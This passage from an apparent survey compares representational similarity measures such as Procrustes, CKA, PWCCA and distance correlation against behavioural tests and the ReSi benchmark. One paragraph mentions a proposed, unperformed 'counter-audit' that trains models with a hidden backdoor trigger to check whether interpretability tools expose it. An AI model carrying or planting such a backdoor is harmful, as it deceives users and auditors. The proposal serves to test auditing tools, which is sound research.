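The paper recommends Procrustes as the measure that most consistently does well. Averaged over the six language rows, the correlations are 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. These gaps are small compared with the differences between rows, and they depend on which tests are included in the average and how they are weighted. Without the deletion row, Procrustes's lead over CKA shrinks from 0.023 to 0.005. If each of the four groups of tests counts equally, PWCCA scores higher than CKA. On the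 image networks, CKA scores slightly higher than Procrustes, at 0.312 compared with 0.303.

Procrustes comes first in only one of the six language rows, the one for antonyms, and second in the other five. The results therefore support Procrustes as a safe choice when one doesn't know which kind of difference to expect. They don't show that it is the best measure for any particular kind, and PWCCA does better in the one comparison with a valid significance test.

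Ding and colleagues argue that similarity measures are still useful when behaviour is the standard, because comparing behaviour directly on a handful of tasks can miss differences that the representations contain. Models with the same probe accuracy on ordinary data often differed widely on unusual data. A measure that uses the whole representation might reveal such a difference before anyone has thought of the right task.

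They also propose extending the approach to other tools for inspecting networks. One could train models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify inputs containing some trigger. A tool meant to explain a model's predictions should then reveal the backdoor. They call this a counter-audit, since it audits the tools people use to audit models, but they don't carry out the experiment.

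### Information a network has and information it uses

Most of the high correlations above come from probes, which can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) separated the information a probe can pick up from the information the network uses. They disabled groups of units in a layer, then measured how much a linear decoder could still extract from that layer and how well the network still performed.

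All the measures tested followed the decoder's results more closely than the network's performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than versions of CCA with regularisation, a penalty that limits CCA's reliance on directions with little variance. Their advantage was smaller when the standard was the network's performance. Some of their success in tests with probes therefore seems to come from using probes as the standard.

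*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps explain this. It connects several similarity measures to linear decoding, and derives bounds between the Procrustes distance and the average difference between decoders. A short calculation illustrates the connection. Suppose a linear decoder has to reproduce a list of target values $z$, one per input, and pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of its squared weights. From the representation $X$ it predicts

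$$M_X z, \qquad M_X = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Now draw the targets at random, independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare the predictions from $X$ with those from $Y$. Their average inner product is $\operatorname{tr}(M_XM_Y)$. Scaling it so that identical representations score 1 gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_XM_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(M_X^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(M_Y^2)}} .$$

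If the penalty is very large, $M_X$ is proportional to $XX^\top$ and this score is linear CKA. If there is no penalty, $M_X$ is a projection onto the directions in $X$, and for layers of equal width the score is CCA with squared correlations. A heavily penalised decoder relies on strong directions, as CKA does, while an unpenalised one can freely amplify weak directions. A test with probes therefore partly checks whether the measure weights directions in the same way as the probe, though this doesn't determine the outcome, because real tasks are not random targets.

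### Comparing predictions instead of accuracies

The procedure of Ding and colleagues counts two networks with the same accuracy as equal in behaviour, even if they get different images wrong. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared behaviour in more detail in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. For each of 19 vision models and 20 datasets, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations, usually from the layer before the output. Some datasets contained altered versions of familiar images, such as silhouettes, and others posed new tasks, such as recognising flowers. They then checked, for every pair of models, whether the classifiers confused the same classes and failed on the same images.

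One table records how similarly the models behave, and each of eight similarity measures gives a table of how similar their representations are. The correlation with the behavioural table was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA. The different ways of comparing behaviour agreed with one another much better than the similarity measures did, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.58 respectively.

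Bo and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates trained from untrained networks. They used $d'$, the gap between the average scores within and across groups, in standard deviations. Procrustes reached 3.73, while CCA and linear predictivity reached 0.57 and 0.55. Linear predictivity did badly because a trained network can predict the activations of an untrained one quite well. Behavioural measures also separated trained from untrained networks clearly, all with a $d'$ of at least 1.68. They hardly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, with a $d'$ of at most 0.61, whereas soft matching reached 1.61.

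The ranking of the measures broadly agrees with that of Hayne and colleagues, but it may depend heavily on the untrained networks. An untrained network behaves very differently from a trained one, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate with behaviour, even if it is a poor guide to differences among trained networks. The three measures that correlated best with behaviour were also the three that separated the groups best. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only coarse distinctions, and that reading out behaviour differently, for example from a few units instead of all of them, could change the results. Their behavioural standard is again a linear probe, so the calculation above still applies.

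### Same behaviour, different hidden layers

These tests assume that representations become less alike as behaviour does, but the example with duplicated units showed that networks computing the same function can get very low similarity scores. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the hidden layers can differ in a network simple enough to analyse completely.

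Their network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the hidden layer is $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. They describe every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task with the smallest possible error. The hidden layer can be transformed by any invertible map that $W_2$ can undo. It can also carry information about the inputs that the task doesn't need, as long as $W_2$ cancels it. As a result, the hidden representations of the inputs can be arranged in almost any way. In one example, the network sorts items into a hierarchy perfectly while their hidden representations form the outline of an elephant.

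The reverse also happens. Two networks can have the same hidden layer and compute different functions, because the difference lies entirely in $W_2$.

Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among the solutions to a task. For unconstrained solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably even though the networks' function never changed. $R^2$ for linear predictivity was only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. It depended mainly on what other information the hidden layers carried. A layer with a lot of irrelevant information could predict a layer without it, but not the other way round.

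Similarity scores become informative again if the solutions are required to minimise certain norms. All solutions that minimise $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, where $X$ here holds one input per column, have the same table of inner products between the inputs' hidden representations, so RSA compares functions reliably. The same is true of solutions that minimise $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, but their table is generally different. Comparing a network of one type with a network of the other therefore gives an imperfect score even if both compute the same function.

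Networks might be economical because their weights are noisy. If random errors $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ disturb the two weight matrices, the output changes by $W_2\Xi_1x + \Xi_2W_1x$, plus a small term that doesn't depend on the weights. The first part grows with the outgoing weights and the second with the hidden activations. With suitably scaled noise, and $P$ inputs, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\right),$$

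where $c$ doesn't depend on the choice of solution. Take one hidden unit and one input of size 1. An incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 give the same output as two weights of 1, but the sum of squares is 100.01 instead of 2. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because its cost depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain the hidden layer either.

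Nonlinear networks have similar freedom to change their representations without changing their behaviour. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. However, they had to force the network into this state. The original network, trained from small initial weights, had a table of similarities that reflected the ten digits. The result therefore shows that networks with the same behaviour can have different representations, but not how much representations differ after ordinary training.

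### Nearly the same outputs

The layer just before the output has less freedom, because behaviour can include the full list of probabilities that a network assigns to all labels. Many classifiers and language models compute these as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)},$$

where the embedding $f(x)$ is the last representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector of weights for label $y$. Suppose two such models with $m$-dimensional embeddings assign exactly the same probabilities to every label for every input. Comparing each label with a fixed label $y_0$ removes the denominator:

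$$\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y_0\mid x) = f(x)^\top\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right).$$

The differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ for $m$ labels form the columns of a matrix $L$, and the second model's differences form $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, so $f(x) = L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$ if $L$ is invertible. If the embeddings also span the whole space, those of the two models differ by an invertible linear map. This identifiability result guarantees a perfect CCA score at this layer, but it doesn't guarantee any particular CKA or Procrustes score, because those scores can change under such maps.

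Real models never agree exactly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that near agreement may not be enough to make two models' representations similar. They measure agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Training a classifier in the usual way amounts to minimising this divergence between the data and the model.

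Their counterexample places the embeddings in a plane, with one cluster per label around a circle. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, and no linear map turns one order into the other. Lengthening the label vectors $g(y)$ in both models pushes the probability of the top label towards 1, so the models' outputs become almost identical while the embeddings do not change. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

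Nielsen and colleagues found similar reshuffling in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA correlation of only 0.55. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one embedding and between the cars and the horses in the other. So equally good networks can have different representations, but the outputs of these two were not nearly identical. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than for any pair in the counterexample.

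Two dimensions are also unusually few for ten classes. With nine or more dimensions, a linear map could generally move the ten cluster centres into any other arrangement, so reordering the clusters would not lower CCA in the same way. Language models, however, have far more labels than dimensions, since every word fragment in the vocabulary is a label. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar outputs and representations, so the problem may shrink as networks grow.

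### A distance that restores the link

KL divergence permits such differences because it gives unlikely labels almost no weight. Suppose one model gives the label "spaceship" a probability of $10^{-4}$ for a picture of a cat and another gives it $10^{-8}$. This difference adds less than 0.001 to the KL divergence, but the log probabilities differ by 9.2, and the position of the embedding depends on them.

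Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the logits, the numbers $f(x)^\top g(y)$ from which a model computes its probabilities. After centring the logits of each input so that they sum to zero, they define $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ as the average squared distance between the two models' lists of logits. They prove that

$$\text{mean CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

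where $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest variance among the principal components of the first model's logits. With 50 dimensions, $\mu_m = 1$ and a squared logit distance of 5, mean CCA must be at least 0.9. The guarantee weakens if the logits barely vary in one of the $m$ directions, because a small disagreement can then hide a large change in the embedding.

A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance if no label ever has a probability below some $\tau$. But the bound multiplies the KL divergence by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, $\tau$ can be at most $1/50{,}000$, so the factor is at least 23 million.

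The difference showed up when Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that recognised 33 kinds of bird. A probe could also read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's embeddings.

| Network | Accuracy on birds | Probe accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
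| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 0.03, so the first student had lost almost all of the linearly readable information about it, even though it named the birds slightly better than its teacher. The experiment shows that two networks can have nearly equal accuracy while their representations differ in a way that matters for another purpose. It doesn't isolate the weakness of KL divergence, because the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. Part of the first student's failure may therefore be due to how well training worked.

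The theory covers only the last embeddings and label vectors, and most of it requires the two models to have embeddings of the same width. Equal outputs give no comparable guarantee about earlier layers.

### What a low correlation can mean

When a measure correlates poorly with behaviour, the measure may be at fault. This likely explains CKA's correlation of 0.192 on HANS in BERT's last layer, because PWCCA reached 0.574 on the same activations. The activations contained information about the behaviour, but CKA gave it too little weight.

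But behaviour may also be too narrow a standard. If the bird networks were judged only by how often they name the bird correctly, the teacher and the first student would count as nearly equal, and the test would penalise any measure that told them apart. With the attribute task added, the test would instead favour measures that distinguish them. Comparing predictions image by image, as Bo and colleagues do and as ReSi does in two of its tests, reveals some differences that overall accuracy hides, but only on the chosen tasks.

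Researchers may also have compared the wrong layer. Two models can share a representation and use it differently, as in the linear networks whose function changed only in $W_2$. In that case a low correlation at the earlier layer is correct. The behaviour may also vary so little across the models that random variation hides any relationship.

Replacing accuracy with a more direct test of function doesn't necessarily help. In model stitching, researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another with a small trained layer, and take good performance as a sign that the two represent similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) reports good performance even after stitching together networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and after stitching clustered random noise into image classifiers. Good performance may therefore show only that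 the inputs fall into clusters that the trained layer can relabel.

Testing several measures on the same models helps to show whether a measure failed because it missed a difference or because the representations didn't contain one, since a single success shows that the difference is there. When every measure fails, as on the test with numbers, the cause remains unclear. Ding and colleagues offer that test as a challenge for future measures, but activations recorded on ordinary sentences may not contain enough information about how a model handles numbers for any measure to succeed.

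## Networks trained to differ: the ReSi benchmark

Behavioural tests mostly rely on differences that training happened to produce. Researchers can also create differences deliberately, for example by training one group of networks on correct labels and another on random ones, and then check whether a similarity measure distinguishes the groups. Klabunde and colleagues combine the two approaches in ReSi (short for "representational similarity"), which runs six tests using 14 network architectures and seven datasets. It covers 24 measures, while earlier comparisons covered only a few popular ones.

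### Models and measures

The seven image classifiers are three residual networks (ResNets), two older convolutional networks (VGGs) and two vision transformers. They are trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet100, which both have 100 classes. The three language models are BERT; ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer; and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or predict whether one sentence follows from another. The other four architectures are graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and its links to other nodes. Two of their three datasets are citation networks, and the third links photographs from Flickr.

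Klabunde and colleagues trained the graph and convolutional networks from scratch and started the transformers from pretrained weights. Fine-tuning BERT with a new seed changes it only a little, so they started from copies of BERT that had different pretraining seeds. They started all the ALBERT networks from one pretrained model, and did the same for SmolLM2.

The 24 measures include SVCCA, PWCCA, linear predictivity, orthogonal Procrustes, linear CKA, RSA and Jaccard similarity. Several less familiar ones matter for the results:

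- Distance correlation centres the two tables of Euclidean distances between inputs and computes the cosine between them. Linear CKA is the same formula with squared distances, so it gives large distances more weight.
- Second-order cosine similarity and rank similarity are neighbourhood measures. The former compares how close each input is to its neighbours in the two networks, and the latter gives extra weight to agreement about the closest neighbours.
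- Representation topology divergence (RTD) is a topological measure that, like RTD-lite, compares how points join into groups.
- The norm difference subtracts one table of distances from the other without rescaling either.
- Three measures reduce each representation to a single number and subtract. One of them, the uniformity difference, compares how evenly the points are spread out.

Some of the 24 measures are closely related. For instance, the angular Procrustes distance is the arccosine of the quantity used to compute the normalised Procrustes distance, so both rank pairs of representations in the same order and get nearly identical results.

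Five of ReSi's six tests use only the last hidden layer, and ReSi compares only models of the same architecture. The two representations in those five tests therefore always have the same width, so ReSi can't show whether a measure gives wide layers inflated scores.

### Tests based on predictions

For the first two tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models per architecture and dataset that differ only in their seeds, which gives 45 pairs. The *accuracy difference* test correlates the similarity of each pair with the difference between the two models' accuracies. It resembles the procedure of Ding and colleagues, but it uses all 45 pairs instead of comparing every model with the most accurate one. It therefore again has the problem that two equally mediocre models can make different mistakes.

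The *output difference* test deals with this by comparing predictions input by input. Two models that are both 90 percent accurate may disagree on anything from none to 20 percent of the inputs. ReSi records the share of inputs on which their top classes differ, and also the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between their class probabilities:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

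The divergence is zero if both models assign the same probabilities, and it can be positive even when they predict the same top class but with different confidence.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that networks' predictions may differ because of their final classifiers rather than their representations. They varied only the seed to rule out as many other explanations as possible.

### Tests based on training conditions

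Three tests use groups of five models each, where the groups differ in their training data. A measure should score two models from the same group as more similar than two models from different groups. The table shows the conditions that Klabunde and colleagues kept for the final benchmark.

| Test | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels | 0, 25 or 100% of labels random | 0, 75 or 100% (SmolLM2: 0 or 100%) | 0, 50 or 75% |
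| Shortcut features | shortcut reveals the label in 0, 50 or 100% of cases | lowest rate and the two highest | 0, 75 or 100% |
| Augmentation | 0, 20 or 80% of links removed | 0, 25 or 100% of words affected (some models: 0 or 100%) | light, medium or maximum noise |

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so it should learn a different representation from a network that learned the real classes. The *randomised labels* test is based on this assumption.

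The *shortcut* test adds a feature that reveals the correct class. In images it is a small dot whose colour stands for the class, in text usually an extra token at the start, and in graphs a code for the label among the node's features. For film reviews, the lowest rate at which the shortcut matches the correct class is 55.8 percent instead of zero, because with only two classes a shortcut that is always wrong would also reveal the answer. All models then process the same test inputs with random shortcuts. A network that relies on the dots should group the images by dot colour, while one that ignores them should group by content.

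The *augmentation* test varies how much the training data are distorted but records the representations on clean data. BERT was robust to typos and changes of capitalisation, so Klabunde and colleagues distorted the text more heavily by deleting, swapping and inserting words or replacing them with synonyms.

ReSi excludes groups of trained networks whose accuracy on held-out data did not clearly separate them from the other groups. Graph networks had lost nearly all connection between features and true labels once more than 25 percent of the labels were random, so the intermediate groups were of little use. For networks trained with shortcuts, the check was whether accuracy fell when the shortcut became uninformative. These checks make the benchmark's expected answers easier to defend, but they limit it to training differences large enough to affect accuracy.

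The last test, *layer monotonicity*, compares layers within one network. Layers further apart have more transformations between them, so their representations should be less alike. For layers $i \le j < k \le l$, the measure must satisfy

$$m(R_i, R_l) \le m(R_j, R_k),$$

where $R_i$ is the representation in layer $i$ and higher values of $m$ mean greater similarity. Layers 1 and 5, for example, must not be more similar than layers 2 and 4. The graph networks used in the other tests had too few layers for this, so Klabunde and colleagues trained new ones with five inner layers.

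### How ReSi scores a measure

The two prediction tests report Spearman's rank correlation, with the sign set so that higher is better. ReSi marks too many of these correlations as statistically significant. If the 45 pairs were independent, a correlation of about 0.29 would be significant at the 5 percent level. But the pairs come from only ten models, and each model appears in nine of them, so one unusual model affects nine pairs.

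For measures that depend on the order of the two networks, the calculation seems to count each pair twice. On one ResNet, linear predictivity and SVCCA both have a correlation of 0.21 with the JSD, but only linear predictivity's is marked as significant. A permutation test that shuffles models instead of pairs would avoid both problems.

The tests with groups report a *conformity rate*, the share of comparisons in which a within-group pair scores higher than a between-group pair. Guessing gives 0.5. They also report the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which is computed from a list of all pairs, sorted from most to least similar. Each within-group pair gets a precision, the share of pairs up to and including it that are within-group, and the area is the average of these precisions. If the order is within, between, within, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the area is 0.83. A perfect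 measure ranks all within-group pairs first and gets 1.

The chance level depends on the number of groups. Two groups of five models have 10 within-group pairs each, so 20 of the 45 pairs are within-group, and a random order should give an area of about 0.44. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs are within-group, and the area should be about 0.29.

The published results don't fit these numbers. In several image tests, the uniformity difference has a conformity rate of exactly 0 and an area of 0.17. A measure that returns the same value for every pair would get these scores, because no within-group pair scores higher than a between-group pair and the area equals the share of within-group pairs. With three groups, that share is 0.17 only if each between-group pair counts twice, once from each model's side, which gives 30 out of 180. With two groups, double counting gives 20 out of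 70, or 0.29. One two-group result is 0.26, which is below 0.28, the lowest possible area if each pair counts once (20 within-group pairs out of 45). The baselines are therefore about 0.17 for three groups and 0.29 for two.

This changes how to interpret the tables. In the augmentation test with BERT and film reviews, which has two groups, none of the 24 measures does worse than guessing if the baseline is 0.29, whereas a baseline of 0.44 would make 17 of them seem to. Distance correlation has the highest area, 0.62, so even the best measure only partly separates the groups. In the test with randomised labels, which has three groups, PWCCA's area of 0.27 on the same dataset looks slightly better than chance, but its conformity rate is 0.48.

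### Rankings

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures for each combination of test, dataset and architecture, then ordered them within each domain by median rank. The table gives the positions of selected measures among the 24.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Jaccard | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Second-order cosine similarity | 1 | 11 | 5 |
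| Rank similarity | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, normalised | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, not normalised | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| RTD | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| Linear predictivity | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |

No measure ranks first on every test, and most measures' ranks vary widely even within a domain. Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbourhood measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language, and Jaccard for vision. Both versions of Procrustes stay in the upper half of the rankings throughout. Distance correlation gets less attention in the paper than CKA, but it is the only measure in the top three in every domain. These rankings favour distance correlation when someone has to choose a measure without knowing which kind of difference to expect.

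The differences between the recommendations for each domain may be due to the number of classes rather than the domain itself. The language tasks have two or three classes, while the image tasks have 100. A language model can solve its task by sorting the inputs into two or three large clusters, and a sentence's ten nearest neighbours within its cluster may then be mostly accidental. That would put neighbourhood measures at a disadvantage on any task with few classes. ReSi has no language task with many classes and no image task with few, so it can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the number of classes.

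Computing time may also affect the choice of measure. On one graph architecture, an average comparison took 0.02 seconds with Procrustes and about 3 seconds with Jaccard, while one topological measure took more than four minutes.

Median ranks don't show how well the measures do in absolute terms. The next table shows results for one model in each domain: GraphSAGE (a graph network) on Flickr, BERT on film reviews, and the smallest ResNet on ImageNet100. The rows for accuracy difference, JSD and layer monotonicity give correlations, and the others give areas.

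| Test and domain | PWCCA | Linear predictivity | Procrustes, normalised | Procrustes, not normalised | Norm difference | Linear CKA | Distance correlation | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference, graphs | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy difference, language | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
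| Accuracy difference, vision | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| JSD, graphs | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.63 | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| JSD, language | −0.32 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| JSD, vision | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Randomised labels, graphs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
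| Randomised labels, language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Randomised labels, vision | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts, graphs | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shortcuts, language | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts, vision | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
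| Augmentation, graphs | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Augmentation, language | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Augmentation, vision | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Layer monotonicity, graphs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Layer monotonicity, language | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
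| Layer monotonicity, vision | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The tests vary greatly in difficulty. When the shortcuts are in images, 17 of the 24 measures have an area of at least 0.97, so the test only separates the worst measures from the rest. When the shortcuts are in film reviews, the three neighbourhood measures have the highest area, at just 0.64.

Accuracy difference is the least informative test. Across the seven architectures on ImageNet100, CKA's correlation with accuracy difference ranges from −0.26 to 0.36. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 0.90 for the larger vision transformer, but Procrustes and Jaccard reach 0.88 on the same models, so the high value is due more to the models than to CKA. The correlations elsewhere are probably weak because models trained with different seeds have nearly the same accuracy. If a model classifies 80 percent of 5,000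 test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points, and many differences between seeds are probably no larger than that.

PWCCA may have done well on HANS because those models shared their pretrained weights. If so, it should do better on ALBERT and SmolLM2 than on BERT in the language results. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, its correlation with the JSD is 0.53 for SmolLM2 and 0.22 for BERT. But for ALBERT it is −0.17, so shared pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

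### How preprocessing changes the results

The two versions of Procrustes use the same formula on centred data. The only difference is that one first scales both matrices to norm 1. Write $a = \|X\|_F$ and $b = \|Y\|_F$ for the overall size of the activations. The distance without scaling then splits into two parts:

$$d^2 = (a-b)^2 + ab\, d_{\text{norm}}^2 .$$

The first part depends only on size and the second mainly on shape. If $a = 10$, $b = 13$ and the squared normalised distance is 0.05, size contributes 9 and shape contributes 6.5. Without normalisation, two networks that arrange inputs in nearly the same way can therefore be far apart.

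This normalisation step strongly affects the results. For BERT models trained on randomised labels, leaving it out raises the area from 0.49 to 0.86. Random labels apparently change the size of BERT's activations, and normalisation removes that difference. For the graph network on Flickr, leaving it out lowers the correlation with the JSD from 0.63 to −0.18.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that when normalisation consistently makes results worse, the size of the activations may carry meaning. This challenges Kornblith and colleagues' requirement that measures ignore uniform scaling. But recognising how a network was trained is a different task from recognising what it computes. The size of the activations can help identify the training even if the next layer's weights fully compensate for it.

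The results also depend on which activations are recorded. BERT produces one vector for each word fragment and one for a special token that the classifier reads. In the shortcut test with sentence pairs, PWCCA's area is 0.56 using the special token's vector and 0.83, the highest of any measure, using the average of all tokens' vectors. Klabunde and colleagues did not vary the settings of individual measures. For example, they always used 10 neighbours.

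### Whether the groups really differ

The tests with groups assume that different training leads to different representations in the last hidden layer. The accuracy checks support this but don't prove it. Suppose two networks both represent the dot colour and the content of an image, but one network's classifier uses the colour and the other's uses the content. Their accuracy would differ greatly on images with random dots, even though their last hidden layers could be identical. Training probably makes this rare, because learning the content does little to reduce the training loss once a network can use the dots.

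Klabunde and colleagues chose the last layer because the predictions come directly from it, which makes the checks more relevant there than at earlier layers. They suggest that probes could show whether the tests are also valid earlier in the network. They concede that they can't fully control what models learn, and that two models with identical behaviour may work differently inside. They reply that the tests still show whether a measure can recover the training condition from the representations alone. That defence is reasonable, but it means ReSi tests whether a measure can detect how a network was trained, which is narrower than testing how well it measures similarity.

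The opposite assumption, that models in the same group are alike, is weaker still for random labels. In the graph tests, each seed also produced a different set of random labels. There is no obvious reason for five networks that memorised five unrelated sets of labels to arrange the inputs in the same way, and the results suggest that they don't. A measure that puts the ten pairs from one group at the top of the list and the other twenty same-group pairs at the bottom has an area of about 0.41. On Flickr, 14 of the 24 measures have areas between 0.42 and 0.46, which suggests that they rate the models as alike in only one group, presumably the one with correct labels.

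The norm difference (0.92) and the uniformity difference (0.90) are among the best measures there, and both respond to the size or spread of the activations. Networks that memorise may have activations of similar size even if they have little else in common. In that case, the test penalises Procrustes and RSA for correctly giving low similarity to networks whose representations differ.

### Whether nearby layers must be more alike

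Information theory gives the monotonicity test some support. If each layer depends only on the one before it, a later layer can't contain more information about an early layer than the layers in between do. But similarity measures compare arrangements of points, not amounts of information. One layer can rearrange the points, and the next can largely restore the earlier arrangement.

The checkerboard pattern that Kornblith and colleagues found among the sublayers of Transformers is an example. ReSi avoids the problem by recording activations only after complete blocks. This also prevents information from bypassing the point of measurement through skip connections, which carry activations past some layers.

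The results for the smallest ResNet on ImageNet100 suggest that the expected order may still be wrong in places. Seven measures, including normalised Procrustes, linear predictivity and Jaccard, have a conformity rate of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.55. These measures work in very different ways, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes independently. More likely, some distant layers of this network really are more alike than some nearby ones, or the preparation of the data made them look so. Early convolutional layers produce a grid of activations for each image, and Klabunde and colleagues had to shrink these grids and sometimes average over all their positions, which they call suboptimal.

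The conformity rate also differs from the correlation because its inequality compares only nested pairs, such as layers 2 and 4 with layers 1 and 5. The correlation also depends on whether layers 1 and 2 are about as similar as layers 4 and 5, although a network may change its representation much more at one step than at another. On the same ResNet, PWCCA satisfies 82 percent of the nested comparisons but has a correlation of only 0.11.

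### Newer measures on ReSi

Other researchers have since used ReSi to evaluate measures of their own. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, proposed manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which combines CKA with nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, it keeps only the $k$ nearest neighbours and gives neighbour $j$ the weight

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-r_i}{s_i}\right),$$

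where $r_i$ is the distance to the closest neighbour. The scale $s_i$ is set so that the weights for every input add up to the same constant $D$. An outlier therefore can't dominate the score as it can with linear CKA. If $L$ is the corresponding table for the other network, the measure becomes

$$\text{MKA} = \frac{\langle K,L\rangle - D^2}{\sqrt{(\|K\|_F^2 - D^2)(\|L\|_F^2 - D^2)}} .$$

For two unrelated networks, $\langle K,L\rangle$ is on average almost exactly $D^2$, so the null baseline is close to zero.

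Islam and colleagues ran the six tests on ImageNet100, on sentence pairs with BERT and ALBERT, and on all three graph datasets. MKA had the best ranks in vision, slightly ahead of a simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. CKA was clearly best in language, and on graphs the measures that focus on neighbourhoods had the same median rank. These results match the original pattern but don't independently confirm it, because they come from the same benchmark. The study compared MKA with versions of CKA, SVCCA and two topological measures, but not with Jaccard, which had originally ranked best in vision.

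*From Layers to Networks* (May 2026) builds new versions of CKA and distance correlation from random walks. It turns each centred table of similarities into a matrix $P$ of probabilities for stepping from one input to another, then compares the matrices after $t$ steps. If $C$ is the centred table, $J$ the matrix with every entry equal to $1/n$, and $\alpha$ a scaling factor, then

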